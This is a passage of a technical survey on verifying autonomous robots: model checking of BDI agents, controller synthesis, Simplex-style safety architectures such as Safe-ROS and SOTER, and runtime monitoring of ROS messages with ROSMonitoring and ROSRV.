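1. V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ Comms′ ⊨ φₐ
2. V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ Comms′ ⊨ φₐ
3. V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ Comms ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ ⊨ φₜ

AJPF establishes premises 1 and 2, where φₐ is the property of the agents' decisions. Uppaal establishes premise 3, where φₜ is the property about time. Together, these premises imply that the complete system satisfies both properties. A prime marks a simplified component. V′ and Comms′ have no deadlines, so "a reply arrives within three seconds" becomes "a reply arrives eventually". Removing the deadlines allows all the real system's executions and more, so any property that holds in all of them also holds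 in the real system. A′ keeps only the agent's inputs and outputs, without its beliefs and intentions.

The theorem has two conditions. No formula may mix time with belief, as in "the agent believes that it will finish within five seconds". The agent's reasoning must also take no time. Assuming this is harmless for a lane change that lasts 15 seconds or more, but not for an emergency stop where 50 milliseconds matter.

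The weakest point is probably the hand-built model, because the theorem holds only if A′ matches the agent's program. Kamali and colleagues extracted formulas from their automata and verified them on the program, which supports the match but doesn't prove it. They also verified the agent without two procedures it would need when communication breaks down: keeping the platoon safe when messages are late, and dissolving it when the delay is too long to recover from. With these included, AJPF could not verify any property.

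*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) adds reasoning about space. A vehicle first claims room in the next lane, and the claim becomes a reservation only if the vehicle decides that changing lanes is safe. During the lane change, the vehicle counts as being in both lanes.

### Translating the rules: vGOAL

A model for a faster checker is useful only if it behaves like the program on the robot. Yang and Holvoet designed the language vGOAL, based on GOAL, so that the same procedure produces both the model and the robot's decisions.

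Yang and Holvoet, in *vGOAL*, define an agent by sets of logical rules. In each cycle the agent goes through these steps:

1. It works out everything that follows from its beliefs and general knowledge, and adds its current goals.
2. It derives constraints, which determine the kinds of action or message that would serve those goals now.
3. It derives the actions that satisfy the constraints and whose preconditions hold.
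4. If there is no such action, it derives messages to other agents, for example to get information that it lacks.
5. It processes the messages it has received and updates its beliefs and goals.
6. It exchanges messages with the other agents.

To build a model, the translator starts from the initial beliefs and goals and applies this procedure to find every possible next state. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. On the robots, the interpreter applies the procedure to one state at a time, using beliefs from the sensors, and communicates with ROS through rosbridge. Yang and Holvoet had already proposed sharing the procedure between translator and interpreter in 2022, together with checking the safety requirements at every step of the run.

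Sharing the procedure removes a common source of error, the hand-written model. It does not protect against a bug in the shared procedure, which would affect the model and the robots in the same way. The run-time check is also much weaker than the check in advance, because it covers only the next state. Two robots might enter a narrow corridor from opposite ends, with every step safe, until neither can go on. Searching all states in advance reveals this problem.

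The translator writes models for two existing checkers, NuSMV and Storm. NuSMV checks properties in computation tree logic (CTL), which can require that at least one possible execution has a given property, as well as that all of them do. For example, CTL can express "from every reachable state, there is a way to complete the delivery", which linear temporal logic can't. Storm checks probabilities. If a robot picks up a load with probability 0.95 and then delivers it with probability 0.95, it completes the task with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. If the rules allow one retry of each action, each succeeds with probability 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, and the whole task with about 99.5%. This assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, which is false if the gripper has a broken finger. The accuracy of the result also depends on the probabilities the developer supplies.

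Yang and Holvoet tried both kinds of check on a real logistics system in which three mobile robots carry loads from pick-up stations to a delivery point and recharge at charging stations. State explosion remains a problem for vGOAL because a specification with several robots and many goals can still produce a very large model. They therefore added an algorithm that looks specifically for errors in such specifications.

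*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) presents software that translates a description of the agent into a model for PRISM, another probabilistic checker. The agent can also query this model during the run to compare the likely consequences of its choices.

### Synthesis as a game

In synthesis, a program takes a requirement and either computes a controller that meets it or reports that none exists. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) uses synthesis to generate supervisors for ROS 2. A supervisor starts the robot's capabilities, such as planning a path or driving along it, and chooses the next one when a capability reports success or failure.

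They write the requirement in a restricted form called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity (1):

(initᵃ ∧ □safeᵃ ∧ □◇liveᵃ) → (initᵍ ∧ □safeᵍ ∧ □◇liveᵍ)

The left side lists assumptions about the environment, and the right side lists the controller's guarantees. Each side covers how a run starts, what must hold at every step, and what must happen again and again (□◇). For the inspection robot, one assumption could be that driving succeeds again and again, and one guarantee could be that the robot reaches its inspection point again and again.

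The synthesis program treats this formula as the rules of a game. At each turn, the environment chooses the inputs (here, the reported outcomes), and the controller responds with the next capability to start. The controller wins if the formula holds for the resulting execution. The specification is realizable if the controller has a strategy that wins however the environment behaves.

The program finds such a strategy by working backwards. For a simple guarantee such as "reach the goal", it starts with the set of goal states. It then adds every state from which the controller can force the game into that set in one turn, whatever the environment does, and repeats this until the set stops growing. If the final set contains the initial state, the controller can win, and the moves recorded during the search form its strategy. Guarantees that must hold repeatedly need nested searches of this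 kind.

Restricting the formulas to GR(1) makes this computationally feasible. The amount of computation grows roughly as 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula, whereas for unrestricted linear temporal logic it can grow as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 5, these values are 32 and about 4.3 billion.

### What can still be wrong with a winning controller

The inspection robot can meet its specification without ever inspecting anything. The specification assumes that driving succeeds, which can happen only if the robot tries to drive. A controller that never starts the motors makes this assumption false, so the implication is true and the controller meets the specification. This is vacuous truth again, but here the controller causes it. With slugs, the synthesis tool that Conner and colleagues use, such a controller must still obey its safety guarantees.

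Well-separation analysis detects specifications that the controller can satisfy by forcing the environment to break an assumption. It keeps the assumptions but replaces the controller's guarantees with one that is impossible to meet. If the controller can still satisfy the specification, it must be able to force the environment to break an assumption.

The supervisor can also get stuck. Conner and colleagues compared several ways to write specifications on six models from four domains: a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated robot that moves objects, and a quadcopter. They tried two formulations of the liveness requirement for capabilities that may need a retry, System-Goal and Fair-Outcome, each with and without "pending memory", which records that a capability has yet to complete. Fair-Outcome with pending memory could produce formally correct supervisors that entered cycles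 from which they could no longer reach the goal. Only System-Goal without pending memory gave usable controllers for all six models under both encodings tested.

Those encodings either give each capability its own yes-or-no variable or represent all the capabilities with a single number. Eight capabilities need eight variables in the first case and three binary digits in the second. The numbered encoding usually made synthesis faster, but its fewer variables did not reliably lead to a smaller controller.

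Before turning a strategy into a ROS 2 state machine, their software therefore checks it for violations of the protocol between supervisor and capabilities, for deadlocks, and for states from which the goal is unreachable. If it confirms a defect, it doesn't generate the state machine. Well-separation analysis only produces a warning. Supervisors generated with both encodings later flew a real quadcopter.

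This audit is useful, but it establishes only that a path to the goal exists from every state, not that the robot will ever complete it. If a door stays locked, the supervisor can keep requesting a path through it and receive a failure each time. Like AJPF, the audit also relies on accurate reports from the rest of the software. If a capability wrongly reports success, a synthesised supervisor will act on the error just as a hand-written one would.

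### RoboSC: supervisors as ROS nodes

Synthesis for ROS can use supervisory control theory instead of games. A developer models each component as a finite-state automaton and specifies requirements. A tool then computes a supervisor that blocks any controllable event that would lead to a violation of those requirements. For example, the supervisor could block a command to drive, but not the arrival of an obstacle.

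RoboSC is one such language and tool. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, the developer specifies ROS nodes as automata whose events are communications on ROS topics, and RoboSC generates supervisory nodes to enforce the requirements.

The extra communication adds an average of 33.5 microseconds to each control cycle. This is an increase of about 957%, which implies that a cycle goes from about 3.5 microseconds to 37. A robot moving at one metre per second covers about 0.03 millimetres in the added time.

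## Can a small verified component keep unverified navigation safe?

Model checking and synthesis deal with the program that makes a robot's decisions. They are little help with a planner such as move_base, a large package that works from estimates and occasionally chooses an unsafe motion. Engineers can instead leave the planner unverified and add a small program that overrules it when the robot is in danger, so that only the small program needs a proof.

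### A complex controller with a simple backup

For example, suppose a program contains a fast, unverified sorting routine and a slow one that has been proved correct. The program runs the fast routine, then checks that the result is in order and contains the same items as the original list. If the check fails or the fast routine takes too long, the program runs the slow one, so the list ends up sorted whatever bugs the fast routine has.

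In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha published an architecture, now known as Simplex, that applies this principle to control systems. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. A Simplex system has a high-performance controller with no guarantee, a safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the system. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was first used to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software safely while a system was running. Engineers now also apply it to neural networks.

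The safe controller may do much less than the one it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex. The inspection robot needs a map, a localiser and a planner to reach an inspection point, but only a zero-velocity command to stop.

A robot is harder to protect than a sorting program because it can't undo a collision and try again. The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent the harm, so much of the difficulty is in choosing when to switch.

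### One safety rule for the inspection robot

Benjumea and colleagues built Safe-ROS, published in November 2025, for inspections at UK nuclear sites. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that the use of AI in the nuclear industry is still limited because safety is difficult to demonstrate.

Safe-ROS divides the robot's software into ordinary navigation nodes, which do the routine work, and a separate safety system that monitors them. The safety system consists of Safety Instrumented Functions, each of which takes a specific action when it detects a hazardous condition. The term comes from the nuclear, chemical, and oil and gas industries. The prototype has one such function, for the rule that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

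The function is a Gwendolen agent with a single plan:

```
+too_close : { True } <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

The agent's Java environment, connected through rosbridge, adds the percept `too_close` when the smallest distance in /scan is below 0.05 metres. The agent then performs the action `stop_moving` and adds the belief `stopped`. To carry out the action, the environment publishes `true` on the topic /gwendolen_control.

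A small Python node, the orchestrator, subscribes to that topic and to /cmd_vel. It normally forwards move_base's velocity commands to the motors unchanged. After it receives `true`, it sends zero velocity instead, so move_base's next command can't restart the wheels.

Benjumea and colleagues checked the agent with AJPF and a model of the orchestrator with Dafny, then tested the complete system in simulation and in a laboratory. A safe stop depends on every link from the laser to the wheels, including several that neither tool covers.

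The first of these is the distance. A laser scan measures distances from the sensor, but the rule concerns distances from the robot. If the LiDAR sits in the middle of the roof, a point 5 cm from it lies inside the robot's outline. Another part of the software may correct for this, but the printed code compares the smallest distance directly with 0.05.

### From "immediately" to "eventually"

Benjumea and colleagues formalized the rule using FRET, a tool that translates structured English into temporal logic. They entered the requirement that whenever `too_close` holds, the agent shall eventually satisfy `stopped`, and FRET produced the formula □(too_close → ◇stopped).

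The original rule required the robot to stop immediately. FRET can express deadlines, but AJPF can't check them and has no "next" operator to refer to the following step. The verified property therefore allows any delay before the robot stops. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest extracting the agent's code and checking its real-time properties separately, as in the work on vehicle platoons.

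The property also moved from the robot to the agent's beliefs. AJPF checked this version:

□(**B** too_close → ◇**B** stopped)

The agent believes `stopped` because the second step of its plan adds that belief. Nothing measures whether the wheels have stopped turning. If the message to the orchestrator got lost, the agent would still believe the robot had stopped.

The plan would satisfy the property even if `stop_moving` were deleted. The remaining plan, `+too_close : { True } <- +stopped;`, never commands the robot to do anything. A better property would be □(**B** too_close → ◇**A** stop_moving), which requires the agent to perform the action, and AJPF can check formulas of this kind. To establish that the robot has stopped, the environment would have to derive `stopped` from a measurement, such as the estimated motion on /odom.

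Repeated stops are another problem. The one-plan program never removes the belief `stopped`, so after the agent stops the robot for one barrel, it still believes `stopped` when the robot gets too close to the next. The printed Java code doesn't remove the percept `too_close` either. The plan runs when the agent *acquires* that belief, so if the percept remained, a second obstacle would not trigger the plan. The Java listing is an excerpt, though, and the full program may clear the percept.

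### Did the check exercise the plan?

For the model check, Benjumea and colleagues replaced the Java environment with a verification environment. The method printed in their paper starts with an empty set of percepts, randomly chooses whether to add `stopped`, and returns the set. It never adds `too_close`.

If the environment supplies nothing else, the agent never believes `too_close` and its only plan never runs. The property would then be vacuously true, and would hold even for an agent with no plans. The listing doesn't show whether this is the case, because Benjumea and colleagues label it a snippet and another part of the class could supply `too_close`. Checking □¬**B** too_close would show whether the agent can ever hold that belief, and the check should fail if it can.

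Even with the right percepts, model checking adds little for an agent this small. It has one unconditional plan with two steps, and a reader can see that both will run if the interpreter works. Benjumea and colleagues say that a hardware cut-off could do the same job as the agent. They chose a BDI language because it expresses safety requirements as explicit beliefs and rules, which makes the decisions transparent and suitable for formal verification. They want to add behaviour that simple hardware can't provide, such as returning to a door. A model checker would be more useful then, because several plans could conflict.

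### What the Dafny proof covers

A Dafny programmer writes down what each method must achieve, and the tool tries to prove that the code achieves it for every input. Benjumea and colleagues proved three statements about the orchestrator:

- At the start, `stop_requested` is false.
- When a message arrives from the agent, `stop_requested` takes the value of that message.
- When a velocity command arrives, the output is zero if `stop_requested` is true and otherwise equals the command.

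Dafny verified all three statements automatically. They are almost identical to the code they describe, which amounts to two assignments and an if-statement, so the proof could hardly have failed. Dafny would still catch a later edit that swapped the branches of the if-statement.

The robot, however, runs a Python node, not this code. The Dafny version is a model that the researchers wrote by hand, and it could differ from the node in several ways that affect safety.

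A ROS velocity command contains six decimal numbers, three for linear speed and three for rotation, but the model's command contains three integers. A Python node that set the forward speed to zero but left the robot turning could still match the model.

The intended property also requires the orchestrator to replace both current and new commands after a stop request. In the model, a stop request only changes `stop_requested`, and the orchestrator sends a zero when the next velocity command arrives. If move_base crashed just after commanding half a metre per second, no next command would arrive and the orchestrator would never send the zero. The robot would then depend on the motor driver to stop it when commands cease.

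The rule for resuming motion after a stop is also unclear. Benjumea and colleagues write that forwarding resumes when no new stop signals arrive, but in the model it resumes only after a `false` message. The printed Java code sends only `true`, so a robot that followed the model would never move again after its first stop.

A robot built from the written description could have a more dangerous fault. The agent's plan runs once, when the agent acquires the belief `too_close`, and sends one stop signal. If the orchestrator resumed navigation when no further signal arrived, move_base would drive on with the obstacle still 5 cm away. The full code may repeat the signal to prevent this, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

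In both versions, the orchestrator lets the robot move unless it receives a message to stop it. The first proved statement guarantees that the orchestrator starts out forwarding commands. So if the Java program crashes or rosbridge disconnects, move_base drives without supervision. It would be safer for the orchestrator to forward commands only while it keeps receiving "all clear" messages, because a crash of the safety system would then stop the robot.

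### What happened in the tests

In both settings, Benjumea and colleagues sent the robot to three inspection points and back to its starting position. The simulated building contained walls and nuclear storage equipment. The robot came too close to them so often that the researchers had to adjust move_base's settings to keep the robot's paths out of unsafe regions. The safety system still intervened several times after this change.

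In the laboratory, the obstacles were cones and barrels. The researchers moved some from their mapped positions before a run and others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold.

These tests are better evidence that the whole chain can work than the proofs are, because they include the LiDAR, rosbridge, the real Python node and the wheels. They don't show how reliably it works, because Benjumea and colleagues don't report the number of runs or how far from the obstacles the robot stopped. The condition "detected" also excludes any obstacle the LiDAR missed.

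The simulation modelled a different place from the laboratory, which makes their results hard to compare. *Simulating the A&V Robot Lab for use in Corroborative Verification* (2026), a project brief from the University of Manchester, proposes building a simulation of the laboratory. Researchers could then run the same task in both and compare the results with the formal models.

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They describe the work as a proof of concept whose guarantees apply mainly to the agent's internal decisions, and they exclude perception errors, message delays and uncertainty in the motors. They don't derive the safety of the whole robot from the interaction of its two subsystems. They also point out that stopping doesn't guarantee safety, because the robot may stop in a hazardous place.

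The two subsystems should eventually be independent, ideally with separate computers and sensors. In the prototype they share a computer and a LiDAR, so a LiDAR fault that hides a barrel from move_base also hides it from the agent. The operating system and the Docker container the software runs in have no safety certification. Nuclear site operators or regulators would also have to accept the verification tools before anyone could deploy the system.

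### SOTER: calculating when to switch

Safe-ROS checks what happens after the agent receives `too_close`, but not whether 5 cm leaves enough room to stop. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) centres on when to switch between controllers. It is a programming framework for robots whose nodes exchange messages on topics, as in ROS. Each module contains an uncertified advanced controller, a certified safe controller and a decision module that switches between them.

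The programmer defines a set of states, Safe, that the robot must never leave, and a smaller set inside it, Safer, in which it has some margin. A state includes everything that affects the robot's motion, such as its position and speed. The decision module runs once every Δ (delta), a fixed period. Write Reach(s, any, t) for all the states the robot could get into within time t from state s, whatever commands it receives. The decision module follows two rules:

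- If the advanced controller is in charge and Reach(s, any, 2Δ) ⊈ Safe, switch to the safe controller. The symbol ⊈ means that at least one reachable state lies outside Safe.
- If the safe controller is in charge and s is in Safer, switch back.

The first rule checks two periods (2Δ) ahead so that the safe controller has a full period in which to run. If it checked only Δ ahead, the robot could pass one check and be at the edge of Safe by the next, too late for the safe controller to act.

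In the code for their drone, Desai and colleagues use a Δ of 150 milliseconds, so 2Δ is 0.3 seconds. A robot with a top speed of one metre per second could cover 30 cm in that time. Even if the robot could stop instantly, the decision module would have to switch whenever a wall was less than 30 cm away. A real robot also needs room to brake, which adds to the 30 cm.

### The conditions and the proof

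Desai and colleagues call a module well-formed if it meets these conditions:

1. **Timing and outputs.** The decision module runs every Δ, both controllers run at least that often, and both publish on the same topics.
2. **Safety.** Reach(Safe, safe controller, ∞) ⊆ Safe. From any safe state, the safe controller keeps the robot safe forever.
3. **Recovery.** From any safe state, the safe controller brings the robot within a finite time to a state from which it will stay in Safer for at least Δ.
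4. **Margin.** Reach(Safer, any, 2Δ) ⊆ Safe. From any state in Safer, no sequence of commands can make the robot unsafe within 2Δ.

The programmer has to exclude from Safe both collisions and any state from which no controller can prevent a collision, such as a drone flying at full speed towards a wall a few centimetres away.

SOTER's main theorem is that a well-formed module that starts safe stays safe. The proof proceeds from one decision to the next. While the safe controller is in charge, the safety condition keeps the robot safe. When the decision module returns control to the advanced controller, the margin condition ensures that the robot will stay safe for 2Δ, and the next check comes after Δ. If that check shows that the robot could become unsafe within 2Δ, Δ of the guaranteed safe time still remains, and the safe controller takes over during that time.

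This proof does not use the recovery condition, which is included for performance. Without that condition, the robot could remain under the safe controller indefinitely.

The theorem depends only on the range of commands the advanced controller can send, not on its code. Developers can therefore replace the controller with a neural network without repeating the proof. However, the decision module must account for the worst command in that range, even if the advanced controller would never send it.

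*A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* instead describes a method that predicts the behaviour of the particular advanced controller over one decision period. The method switches to the safe controller if the system could leave the region from which that controller can recover. It finds this region using a barrier certificate, a function whose zero level marks a boundary that the system can't cross under the safe controller. Predicting a particular controller's behaviour can delay unnecessary switches, but a new advanced controller needs a new analysis.

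### The drone experiments

Desai and colleagues tried SOTER on a drone that patrols a simulated city and must neither hit a building nor run out of battery in the air. They also flew the generated code on a real 3DR Iris drone.

The advanced flight controller came from PX4, an open-source autopilot. It was fast, but at high speed it overshot and followed paths that ran into obstacles. The researchers generated the safe controller with FaSTrack, a tool that computes controllers with a guaranteed limit on how far they stray from the planned path. The drone averaged 10 seconds to fly past four points with the PX4 controller alone, 24 with the safe controller alone and 14 with SOTER switching between them.

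A second module protected the battery. It landed the drone if

b − c < L,

where b is the remaining charge, c is the most that any command could use in 2Δ, and L is the charge needed to land. If landing took 10% of the battery and the worst command could use 1%, the drone would start to land when its charge fell below 11%. The researchers calculated L for the greatest height the drone reached, so a low-flying drone landed earlier than necessary. It could resume its patrol only with more than 85% charge.

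A third module checked the routes from a planner into which the researchers had deliberately inserted bugs.

They then simulated 104 hours of flight, about 1,500 kilometres. The advanced controllers flew the drone more than 96% of the time. A safe controller took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours.

In all 34 crashes, the decision module had switched to the safe controller, but the computer didn't run it in time. Roughly a quarter to a third of the dangerous situations therefore ended in a crash, depending on whether the 109 interventions include the crashes. The theorem still holds, because these runs violated its timing condition. Desai and colleagues used an ordinary operating system's timers. They believe a real-time operating system, which can guarantee when a program runs, would prevent such crashes, but they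 left that for future work.

The theorem depends on other assumptions that the experiments didn't test. Desai and colleagues assumed that all obstacles are fixed and known in advance, that there is no wind, and that the estimates of the drone's state are accurate within known bounds. The programmer must also establish the safety and margin conditions with separate tools, and any error in the model of the drone carries over into the proof.

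Damage to the machine can invalidate that model. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a Simplex design may fail when a physical fault changes how the system moves. For example, a drone with a chipped propeller may climb more slowly than the safe controller's model predicts. They propose a modified architecture that addresses software and physical failures together.

### SOTER on ROS: looking ahead in waypoints

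In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the framework so that the same robot software could run on ROS or other platforms. They wrote the robot's logic in P, a language in which components are state machines that exchange events, each with its own queue. A compiler translates the P code into C++, which the ROS build tools turn into an executable. The controllers and monitors are separate C++ modules that a developer can replace.

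Here, Δ is instead the number of waypoints, the successive points of a planned path, that the decision module examines. If one of the next Δ waypoints is in a dangerous place, the safe controller takes over. In one simulation, a drone explored a five-by-five grid surrounded by walls that its planner had no information about. The safe controller brought the drone back to the middle whenever the planned path led too close to a wall. The drone stayed further from the walls with Δ = 2 than with Δ = 1.

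Checking waypoints is simpler than calculating every reachable state, and Shivakumar and colleagues describe the delay as near zero. But it is a weaker safeguard, because the drone can overshoot into a wall between two safe waypoints, as happened with the PX4 controller in the earlier experiments. Checking a number of waypoints also doesn't guarantee a minimum time until danger, which depends on their spacing and the drone's speed. SOTER's original theorem therefore doesn't cover this check by itself.

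A second simulation had two TurtleBot3 robots making deliveries. Three monitors watched each robot, and each had its own response:

- **Collision avoidance:** one robot waits until the other has reached the shared destination.
- **Geofencing:** the robot skips a destination if the path would take it off the grid.
- **Battery:** the robot goes to its charging station.

If several monitors report danger at once, only one safe controller can drive the robot. Shivakumar and colleagues set the priority by hand, with collision avoidance first, then geofencing and then the battery. A robot with a nearly empty battery could therefore run out of charge while waiting for another robot. The original SOTER includes a theorem that several modules keep their guarantees when combined, but it applies only if no two modules control the same output. Here all three modules steer the same robot, so developers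 have to check the combination separately.

### Switching too early or too late

The three designs make different assumptions about when and how the safe controller takes over:

| Design | When it takes over | What it does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-ROS | An obstacle is within 5 cm | Sends zero velocity | The LiDAR detects the obstacle, messages arrive, and the robot can stop in time |
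| SOTER | The robot could become unsafe within 2Δ | Runs a certified controller | The map and motion model are right, and every controller runs on schedule |
| SOTER on ROS | One of the next Δ waypoints is dangerous | Runs a safe controller chosen for that danger | The robot stays close to its planned path, and the priorities suit the situation |

Under SOTER's conditions, the Safe-ROS rule has a gap because Benjumea and colleagues don't derive its 5 cm distance from the robot's speed or its delays. A robot moving at one metre per second covers 5 cm in 50 milliseconds, so 2Δ could be no longer than that. The agent would have to check the distance at least every 25 milliseconds, and the robot would have to stop instantly. A slower robot would have more time.

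Safe-ROS also doesn't meet the recovery condition. A robot that has stopped 5 cm from the barrel stays there because the orchestrator blocks the command to back away. Somebody may then have to enter the waste store, which the robot was supposed to prevent. But Safe-ROS needs no map for its safety check, and the laboratory robot stopped for obstacles that had moved. The SOTER drone had no such protection against new obstacles.

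Switching too late can cause a collision, whereas switching too early mainly delays the robot. The inspection robot already stopped frequently in simulation, and a larger threshold would have made it stop more often and might have prevented it from passing through a narrow gap at all. SOTER's programmers face a similar choice when they set the period Δ. A long period moves the switching boundary farther from the obstacles, so the slow controller covers more of the map. With a short period and a large Safer region, control may switch back and forth between the two controllers.

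The more states a safe controller can recover from, the later the system can switch to it from the main controller. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, give a mobile robot several safe controllers and compute during the run which states these controllers can recover from in the current situation. Their system kept the robot safe when they injected faults and when the main controller had been trained to imitate examples. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which was less than 10% of the control period. The worst case, almost 150 times the average, is the figure to plan for because a single late switch can cause a crash.

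## How does a monitor read and judge ROS messages?

SOTER's decision module checks for one fixed kind of hazard. To check other requirements, such as whether every status report matches an earlier battery reading, developers can generate a monitor from a configuration file and a formal property. *ROSMonitoring* (2020), by Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues, presents a tool in which a ROS node, the monitor, intercepts the messages and a separate program, the oracle, judges them.

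### From a velocity command to a verdict

Suppose no command to the inspection robot may exceed one metre per second. The developer lists the topic in the configuration file:

```
topics:
  - name: cmd_vel
    type: geometry_msgs.msg.Twist
    action: filter
    side: publisher
```

Other lines name the node that publishes on the topic, the file that launches this node, and the oracle's network address. The rest is automatic:

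1. A generator script adds a line to the launch file of the planner, move_base: `<remap from="cmd_vel" to="cmd_vel_mon"/>`. The planner now publishes on /cmd_vel_mon, but the motor driver still subscribes to /cmd_vel, so the commands no longer reach the wheels.
2. The script also writes the monitor, a Python node that subscribes to /cmd_vel_mon and publishes on /cmd_vel. This closes the gap.
3. During the run, the planner sends a command with a forward speed of 1.2. The monitor converts it into a JSON event, roughly `{"topic": "cmd_vel", "linear": {"x": 1.2}}`.
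4. The monitor sends the event to the oracle over a WebSocket.
5. The oracle evaluates the property on the events so far and replies. If the new event is inconsistent with the property, the reply contains the attribute `error`.
6. The monitor logs the event. Because the action is `filter`, it republishes the command on /cmd_vel only if the reply contains no error.

With the action `log`, the monitor records events without blocking any. It can also publish a warning on a separate topic that contains the offending message, the violated property and the time.

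The monitor's code doesn't depend on the logic used to write the property. Any program that accepts JSON over a WebSocket can be the oracle. Ferrando and colleagues supply two oracles. One uses the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which describes the permitted sequences of events, and the other uses Reelay, a C++ library for past-time temporal logic.

The RML oracle was tested on a simulated Curiosity rover. The property it checked limits the speed to 10 in a turn and 15 when driving straight, and the monitor discarded faster commands. The researchers chose these limits by testing which speeds kept the rover from rolling over, so the monitor enforces them exactly but can't detect whether they are too high for a steeper slope.

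The rover's commands came from a person rather than from a ROS node, so the researchers remapped the subscriber's side instead of the publisher's. On the inspection robot, if the developer remaps only move_base, a joystick node can still publish on /cmd_vel and drive the wheels unchecked. Remapping the motor driver puts the monitor between the driver and every publisher on that topic. The developer can also skip remapping, for example to monitor proprietary code, but then the monitor can only observe messages, not intercept them.

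### ROSRV: interception at the master

ROSRV, the 2014 monitor that is inserted between nodes when they register, needs no remapping. Huang and colleagues moved the real ROS master to a port hidden behind a firewall and put their own program, RVMaster, at the standard port. Every node, including one started mid-run, then registers with RVMaster without changes to its code or launch file.

RVMaster can also refuse a registration. One policy for the LandShark allows only the operator's computers to publish on the topic that fires the paintball gun. But RVMaster identifies computers by their network addresses, which an attacker can fake.

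A ROSRV property consists of events with code attached. The rule that stops the LandShark from shooting itself has two events. Each message about the joints sets a flag to true if the gun's tilt is above −0.45 and to false otherwise. Each trigger message gets through only if the flag is true. Developers can also write patterns of events in temporal logic or as regular expressions.

ROSRV delayed messages by a few milliseconds in a system with just over ten nodes. All its monitors ran in one process, which Huang and colleagues expected to become a problem in larger systems. A more important limitation was that ROSRV works only with Groovy Galapagos, a ROS 1 release that lost support in 2014. Ferrando and colleagues give this as a main reason for building ROSMonitoring. ROSRV's method of replacing the ROS master also would not work in ROS 2, which has no master.

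### What can a monitor conclude from an unfinished run?

*ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three verdicts: satisfied (⊤), violated (⊥) and not yet known (?). Under the usual definitions, a property is satisfied if it holds in every possible continuation of the run and violated if it holds in none. Otherwise the verdict is not yet known, and the monitor has to wait.

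Here are the verdicts for a short run of the inspection robot:

| Step | Speed (m/s) | Arrived? | Always at most 1 m/s | Eventually arrives | Arrives by step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | no | ? | ? | ? |
| 2 | 0.8 | no | ? | ? | ? |
| 3 | 0.8 | no | ? | ? | ⊥ |
| 4 | 1.2 | no | ⊥ | ? | ⊥ |
| 5 | 0.0 | yes | ⊥ | ⊤ | ⊥ |

If the monitor had declared "eventually arrives" violated after step 4, the arrival at step 5 would have proved it wrong. With the deadline, the monitor can report the violation at step 3.

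The monitor never returns the verdict ⊤ for the speed limit while the robot is running, so a run that ends without an alarm has the verdict ?. A developer can easily mistake this verdict for a proof that the planner respects the limit.

No finite run can settle some requirements, such as □(too_close → ◇stopped). For these, some oracles split the third verdict into ?⊤ (partial satisfaction) and ?⊥ (partial violation). If the robot has not stopped since a too_close alert, the verdict would be ?⊥.

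This finer verdict can cause problems if the monitor filters messages. ROSMonitoring 2.0 also checks services, and it refuses a service request if the verdict is ⊥ or ?⊥. If the property is "eventually arrives", a request to start driving could get ?⊥ because the robot hasn't arrived yet, and the monitor would then refuse the request that could have made the property true.

Reelay avoids some of these difficulties because its formulas refer only to the past. Its operator "once p" is true if p holds now or held earlier. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues use it to require that a status report follow each accepted battery reading within 100 steps. At every step, their formula checks whether a reading accepted at least 100 steps ago still has no report.

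A step isn't necessarily a fixed length of time, though. If the oracle takes a step only when an event arrives, it stops counting when the nodes stop publishing. If all the robot's nodes crashed, the oracle would then never detect a missed deadline.

### How many messages can it handle?

Ferrando and colleagues tested ROSMonitoring with ten nodes, each publishing on its own topic and subscribing to the other nine. They used a property that was always true and quick to evaluate, so they mainly measured the overhead of intercepting messages. At 100 messages a second on each topic, or 1,000 in total, the monitor made practically no difference and delayed each message by less than a millisecond.

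At 5,000 messages a second in total, a single monitor made the system almost four times slower, an overhead of about 270%. With one monitor per topic, the overhead fell to about 9%. At 10,000 messages a second, even ten monitors couldn't keep up.

A system that is 3.7 times slower handles about 1,350 messages a second instead of 5,000, so each message takes about 0.7 milliseconds. This rough estimate fits the first result, because at 1,000 messages a second the monitor has one millisecond for each.

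When messages arrive faster than this, they queue and the delay grows quickly. At 500 messages a second per topic, it reached several seconds but stayed under five. A robot moving at one metre per second could be metres past an obstacle by the time the monitor reported it.

Evaluating the logic probably takes little of this time. In *RyBench*, Dündar and Ulus (2026) sent Reelay 100,000 JSON events a second and measured the time from sending an event to receiving the verdict. The median was under a microsecond through shared memory and about 20 microseconds through the network software on the same computer. They built Reelay directly into a C++ program, whereas ROSMonitoring uses a Python node and waits for the oracle to answer over a WebSocket.

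ROSMonitoring sends events to the oracle one at a time to preserve their order, and this is its main bottleneck. The ROS 2 version still does this. Paltrinieri and Ferrando explain that all the topics of one monitor share a connection and a lock, so a burst of messages on one topic can delay the check on another. A developer can give /cmd_vel its own monitor, but a rule that relates /cmd_vel to /scan needs an oracle that receives both.

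### When messages arrive in the wrong order

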